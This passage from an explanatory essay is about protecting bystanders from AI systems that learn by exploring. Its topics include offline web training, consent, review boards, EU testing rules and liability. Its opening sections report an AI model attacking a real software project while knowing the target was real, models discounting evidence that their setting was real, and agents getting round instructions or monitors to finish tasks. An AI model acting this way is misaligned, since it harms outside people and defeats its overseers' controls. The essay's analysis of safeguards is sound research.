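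OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. A pause protects outsiders while it lasts, but whether they are safer afterwards depends on what the company changes during the pause.

### A model's stated concern for others

A simpler safeguard would be to tell the model that its actions affect real people and rely on it to be careful. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

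One scenario can't show how models behave in general, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's answers about harm as a safeguard. A model that recognises a harm when asked about it may still cause that harm while pursuing a task. A developer that asks its agent about hacking strangers and gets thoughtful replies has learned little about what the agent will do during a difficult assignment.

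If a model often judges an attack correctly when asked about it separately, a second copy of the model could act as a shield, like the Blocker in the Atari experiments. As with the Blocker, the agent might learn to exploit the copy's mistakes.

According to IANS, OpenAI now requires the limits on what an agent can reach to hold even when the agent keeps trying to get past them.

### A stored copy of the web

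On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its most advanced ("frontier") models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now practise on cached copies and simulated versions of websites. A cached copy is enough for tasks that involve only reading, but if the agent has to fill in a form or place an order, the developer has to build a simulated site that responds.

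OpenAI argued that its models still need to learn how to search and use web applications, but that a capable, misaligned agent with live access could affect systems outside the company's control. It called offline training the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and said the policy would last until safeguards improve.

Using stored copies of websites protects bystanders, because an agent can vandalise a stored wiki 10,000 times without leaving anyone a page to clean up. It also makes rare intrusions much easier to measure. To be 95 percent confident that an agent intrudes in fewer than one task in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks in a row without an intrusion. Running that many tasks on other people's websites would be reckless, but running them on stored copies uses only computing time.

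The protection isn't complete. OpenAI considers total isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). The company also accepts that more powerful models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

Training agents offline also costs money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that keeping data centres separate from the internet would mean embedding research teams inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else". He doubted that the safety benefit justified one company bearing that cost alone. His objection applies most strongly to complete isolation, which is stricter than what OpenAI has done. Ammon News reports that employees at leading laboratories had insisted that training in cut-off environments would be nearly infeasible.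 OpenAI's decision suggests that they overstated the difficulty, though its cost and any loss in the models' skills aren't yet known.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (July 2026), before the offline policy. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, but argued that the underlying problem remains if a model will get round its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task. His objection also applies to training on the stored web, which protects others during training but may not change what the agent learns to do.

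Training on stored copies of websites could even make the learned behaviour worse. The copies leave out people's reactions, such as a user complaining about misuse, an administrator blocking the agent or a reader believing a false entry. Unless the designer penalises intrusions, the agent may therefore learn that they have no consequences. An agent that has practised only on imitations might also treat a real site as another imitation, as the Claude models did when they discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

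The finished agent will still affect real people, because customers want it to book real tables and search real records. If it intrudes in one task out of 100,000 and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it will intrude 100 times a day. Offline training is still the better choice for early learning, when the agent makes the most mistakes and each success reinforces whatever led to it. Before release, a developer should add site owners, and the losses the agent could cause them, to the simulation. The developer should then test a version of the agent that no longer learns on a few live sites whose owners have agreed to the test and know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

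## Consent, compensation and outside review

Website owners can agree or refuse to let an AI agent practise on their site, but pedestrians rarely get to choose whether a delivery robot practises around them. In the earlier example of the resident whose front door opens onto the fast route, nobody asked her what she would accept, so the multiplier λ reflected only what one more intrusion was worth to the operator.

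Even if a person had her own limit on how much a delivery robot's exploration could harm her, she wouldn't know that the robot was experimenting, and she couldn't tell it to stop. The operator, which profits from each delivery, would still set that limit. Permission, notice, a right to refuse and an independent decision about the limit all have to come from outside the learning algorithm.

### Small risks that nobody agreed to

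People impose small risks on each other all the time. If everyone on the pavement could veto a car journey, nobody would drive. The philosopher Jonathan Herington raised a similar problem at a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections, recorded in its *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). When a study affects a whole community, researchers can't leave out an objector without stopping the study for everyone.

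The strongest case for imposing small risks is that the people exposed to them benefit overall. Suppose experiments on the shopfront strip raise each resident's chance of injury by one in a million this year, and what the robot learns lowers it by one in a million in each of the next ten years. Every resident then has a good reason to accept the experiments. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing somebody to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

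The example assumes that the people who bear the risk share it equally and benefit equally. A frail man faces a higher risk than average, and a visitor may never benefit. A low risk to each person can also add up across a large population. If robots impose a one-in-a-million risk on 10 million people, about ten of them will get hurt without having agreed to the risk.

Telling people about a risk also matters. Seema Shah, a bioethicist at the workshop, pointed out that people who don't know about a risk can't take precautions, which is most serious when the risk is unusual. Pedestrians know how to deal with a bicycle, but not with a robot that may suddenly change its behavior. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, adds that consent is one of the main protections for research subjects, so people who can't give it presumably need stricter protection of other kinds.

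The comparison with driving also supports the objectors. Drivers have to pass tests and obey speed limits set by others and, in most countries, carry insurance. A firm that sets its own harm budget faces much less outside control. A firm can't ask every pedestrian for permission, but that seems to justify small risks only if someone outside the firm sets the limit, the public is notified and injured people are compensated.

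The workshop's speakers disagreed about how much risk is too much. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches medical ethics, described a panel that assessed a plan to infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The volunteers might have infected sexual partners or fetuses, so the panel wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero. The researchers couldn't guarantee that, and the panel advised against the study. US rules are looser for research subjects who haven't consented, generally allowing "minimal" risk, or about as much as people face in daily life. Negligence law is looser still and allows any risk that is reasonable given the value of the activity and whether a safer way exists. Fernandez Lynch thought that bystanders need no more protection than subjects who don't consent, and that the choice between "minimal" and "reasonable" risk depends on whether research is special compared with other risky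 activities.

"Daily life" is an unclear standard of acceptable risk on a street where cyclists already knock people down. Infection researchers face the same problem where a disease is common. Some people interviewed for *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* thought a small extra risk hardly mattered in such places, while others worried about rare but severe outcomes. A high background risk seems a poor reason for adding to it, since people on a dangerous street already bear more than their share.

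### The Facebook and Reddit experiments

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one group, Facebook hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Facebook hid negative posts from a second group and random posts from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones.

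The experiment had a tiny effect on the average user but drew a large public reaction. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's editor later published a statement of concern that users might not have been able to consent or opt out. Facebook also set up an internal review process.

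The friends whose posts disappeared from readers' feeds were bystanders. Their posts stayed visible on their own pages, but a friend who wrote that she was lonely may have received fewer replies that week. The study measured the words readers used but didn't measure the replies their friends received.

The second experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to that person. According to the researchers' draft, the comments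 changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025, Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the researchers decided not to publish.

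The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, as it would many experiments on persuasion, and that they had read every comment before posting it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving its members. The experiment also harmed members whose opinions were not being tested, because they had read the invented rape survivor's story and answered it in good faith.

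In both cases, people chose the treatments and software carried them out. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues considered reinforcement-learning systems that explore by themselves, which they call autonomous experimentation. They thought the ethical questions were urgent because such systems were moving into services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare, and they warned that some common safeguards may not work for these systems.

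An ethics committee can read a plan to compare two versions of a news feed. But a learning system may start thousands of small comparisons a day and choose each one from the results of the last, so there is no finished plan to read and no way to list the treatments on a consent form. The committee could still approve the set of actions that the system may try, the limit on harm and the conditions for stopping. Because the system would keep choosing new experiments after approval, it would need more continuous supervision than an experiment planned in advance.

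### Whether review boards should count bystanders

In the United States, institutional review boards check research on human subjects. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, no specific limit applies to the risk that a study may impose on people who aren't its subjects, and researchers don't need those people's consent. A learning robot's trial may never get a board's full review, because it may not count as human-subjects research, just as SELFI's trial didn't.

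Jonathan Kimmelman's 2005 article, *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders*, drew attention to the gap. He defines bystander risk as possible harm to identifiable people, other than the subjects, that results directly from the research and not from later use of its findings. *Beyond Human Subjects* (Kimmelman, 2012) treats such harms as externalities, which the parties to the research should prevent or absorb. He wants review boards to ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether someone with proper authority is already managing that risk. If nobody is, the board should examine the researchers' own plan and have it revised.

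Hausman thinks review boards are the wrong bodies. He gives four reasons:

- Protecting outsiders requires general policy, and boards decide one study at a time.
- Much dangerous research has no human subjects, so boards never see it.
- A board that looks after outsiders may protect the subjects less well.
- Members used to judging risks that people have accepted may apply the same standard to people who accepted nothing.

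One of Hausman's examples is a plan to give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the operation could have introduced a new disease into the human population. The review board considered only the patient, and felt able to do so because it had been assured that others knew about the wider risk. Hausman still held his view at the 2021 workshop, though he asked what other institution could review such risks.

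*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) proposes that agencies that fund research keep a national list of reviewers and watch for two warning signs, as UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* explains. The signs are substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and disputed risk combined with a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. A small panel would then assess the study and publish its opinion. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the US government advisory committee SACHRP, instead recommends using the existing review boards. They would review risk to people outside the study only when it is more than minimal, and rely on specialist bodies where those exist.

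Hausman's second reason is the most important for learning robots. A pedestrian faces the same risk whether a university or a delivery firm runs the trial, but a firm that funds its own trial has no funding agency to convene a panel. A city that licenses the robots would be a better reviewer. It could also add up the intrusions of ten firms at the same front door, which no single firm's board could do.

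### One robot on one street

Suppose a firm wants its robot to make 600 exploratory passes along the shopfronts in a month, and estimates a one-in-50,000 chance of knocking somebody over on each pass. A review that borrows from these proposals could go as follows:

1. The firm lists the people it might affect who aren't its customers, including shop staff, night cleaners and residents.
2. It estimates their risk. The 600 passes cause 0.012 falls on average, or 2.4 in a million for each of the 5,000 people who use the strip. A frail man who sits outside the café every afternoon might face 100 times that, about one in 4,200.
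3. The city compares these figures with the ordinary risks of the street and asks for a safer design. Moving the passes to the early morning would spare the man but not the cleaners, so the robot also has to go slowly.
4. The firm puts up signs with the dates, a telephone number and another route. Residents can have the robot keep away from their doors.
5. The city sets the harm budget and a rule for stopping, such as any contact with a person, and publishes its decision. The firm can't change either during the test.
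6. The firm reports near misses and complaints to the city and pays for injuries.

The average risk in step 2 looks negligible, but it would have hidden the risk to the man outside the café. Step 4 is weaker than consent because some people can't read a sign, and a wheelchair user may have no other route. Letting people refuse can also reduce the robot's reward. If the fast route runs past one resident's door and she says no, the robot earns 6 points a trip instead of 7, so the firm would have a reason to offer her something for agreeing.

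Medical researchers sometimes reduce the need for consent by isolating the source of the risk. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping infected volunteers in a clinic while they are contagious, or else monitoring the surrounding area for the strain. Isolation burdens the volunteers, but isolating a robot burdens the firm instead, so the firm has less excuse for skipping a fenced-off trial.

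### Testing on a small part of the world first

Drug trials also limit harm by starting with a few people, waiting for side effects and then enrolling more. *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance* (Åslund and Lomuscio, 2024) turns this practice into a rule for a learning system. The environment consists of cells, which might be patients, fields or users of a website. Regulators, such as a website's moderators, can report that a cell's state is safe or unsafe, or stay silent. The system doesn't know in advance what they will report, so it can learn about side effects its designers never listed.

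The general constraint limits the probability that a given number of cells will be unsafe after a given wait. Designers can set different limits for different groups, such as children or people who have consented. The version in the experiments was

P(at least one cell is unsafe two steps from now) ≤ 0.5.

The system starts with a policy that its designers know to be safe and works out a more rewarding one. It then goes through the cells one at a time, in random order. For each cell, software checks whether the constraint would still hold with the new policy under the worst dynamics that fit the data so far. If so, the cell gets the new policy; otherwise it keeps its old one. Data from each cell improves the predictions for all of them.

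Suppose that, by the worst plausible estimate, the new policy has a 0.2 probability of making a cell unsafe within two steps. With three cells on the new policy, the chance of at least one unsafe cell is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, which the constraint allows. A fourth cell would raise that chance to 59 percent. If good results lower the estimate to 0.01, the system can extend the policy to 68 cells.

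Åslund and Lomuscio proved that, under their assumptions, the system will with high probability keep to the constraint throughout learning. They tested it on a simulated recommender with three cells: an ordinary user, a child and a moderator. The most extreme content earned the most reward and was also the most likely to be reported as unsafe. When users could recover from extreme views, the system learned slowly at first but eventually approached the best reward it could safely get, and unsafe states became rarer. When the most extreme state was permanent, harm stayed within the limit but didn't decline.

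The limit of 0.5 is only an illustration and would be unacceptable for injuries. The assumptions are also hard to meet outside a laboratory. The regulators must never contradict each other, and nothing that happens in one cell may affect another. Spillovers between Airbnb hosts broke the second condition, and pedestrians break it when they walk from one cell into another. People in the first cell take the greatest risk for everyone else's benefit, so where possible they should be people who have agreed to go first.

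### European rules for real-world tests

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act covers some tests of this kind, in which a company tries a high-risk system on the public before putting it on the market. The systems covered include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and, since amendments in 2026, AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules. The company must get a national authority to approve its testing plan, although no reply within 30 days counts as approval unless national law provides otherwise. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

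Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, the company must also get informed consent from the "subjects of testing" before they take part. Subjects can refuse, or withdraw later without giving a reason. But the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so a pedestrian who walks past has no right to be asked. She probably won't hear about the test either, because although the company must register it with the details listed in *Annex IX*, only the authorities can read the entry by default.

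Bystanders get some protection. The company must report serious incidents whoever the victim is, and it is liable under existing law for damage it causes during the test.

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those for AI in regulated products to 2028. The postponement includes the section that classifies systems as high-risk, so lawyers may argue about what the testing rules cover in the meantime.

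Cars fall under the new EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, which lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests and requires any state that allows them to adopt its own framework. Whether a delivery robot counts as high-risk depends on its design and on the product law that applies to it. The Facebook and Reddit experiments would probably fall outside these articles, because neither a news feed nor a debating bot is on the list. The articles also don't cover a robot that keeps learning after it reaches the market, because they apply only to tests before that point.

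### Paying the people who get hurt

Liability law can compensate an injured person financially, which a penalty in a reward function does not do. A negligence rule requires the operator to pay only if it was careless, while strict liability requires it to pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose slowing down at doorways would cost the operator 5 cents a pass and would prevent a one-in-a-million chance of a fall that costs the victim €40,000. The expected harm is 4 cents a pass. A court that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents would find it reasonable not to slow down, so under negligence the victim pays the €40,000 herself. Under strict liability the operator pays. It still won't slow down, because 4 cents is less than 5, but it has a reason to drop any pass that earns less than 4 cents, which it would keep making under negligence.

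Strict liability suits exploration better than negligence does, because a careful experiment can still injure somebody and the operator keeps what it learns. The main objection is that strict liability could discourage useful experiments whose benefits go mostly to other people. A city that wants those benefits could share the cost of compensation with the operator instead of leaving the victim to bear the loss.

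A new European product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. An injured bystander can claim compensation without proving carelessness, but generally still has to prove a defect. A prototype on trial may not count as being on the market, so the directive may not cover it. In the United States, even research subjects had no general right to compensation for injuries in 2014, according to Health Care Ethics USA.

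Both rules work badly for small harms. Few people would sue over a blocked pavement, and users of a manipulated forum may not know they were manipulated. If three-quarters of victims never claim, the operator's expected payment falls from 4 cents a pass to 1. A fund that firms pay into for every trip could compensate people without a lawsuit, though somebody would still have to decide how much to pay for a blocked pavement.

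An injured pedestrian also needs evidence. They can't tell by watching whether the robot swerved to explore or because a sensor failed, and only the operator has the records. Cities could require operators to log which actions were exploratory and to give that log to anyone the robot injures.
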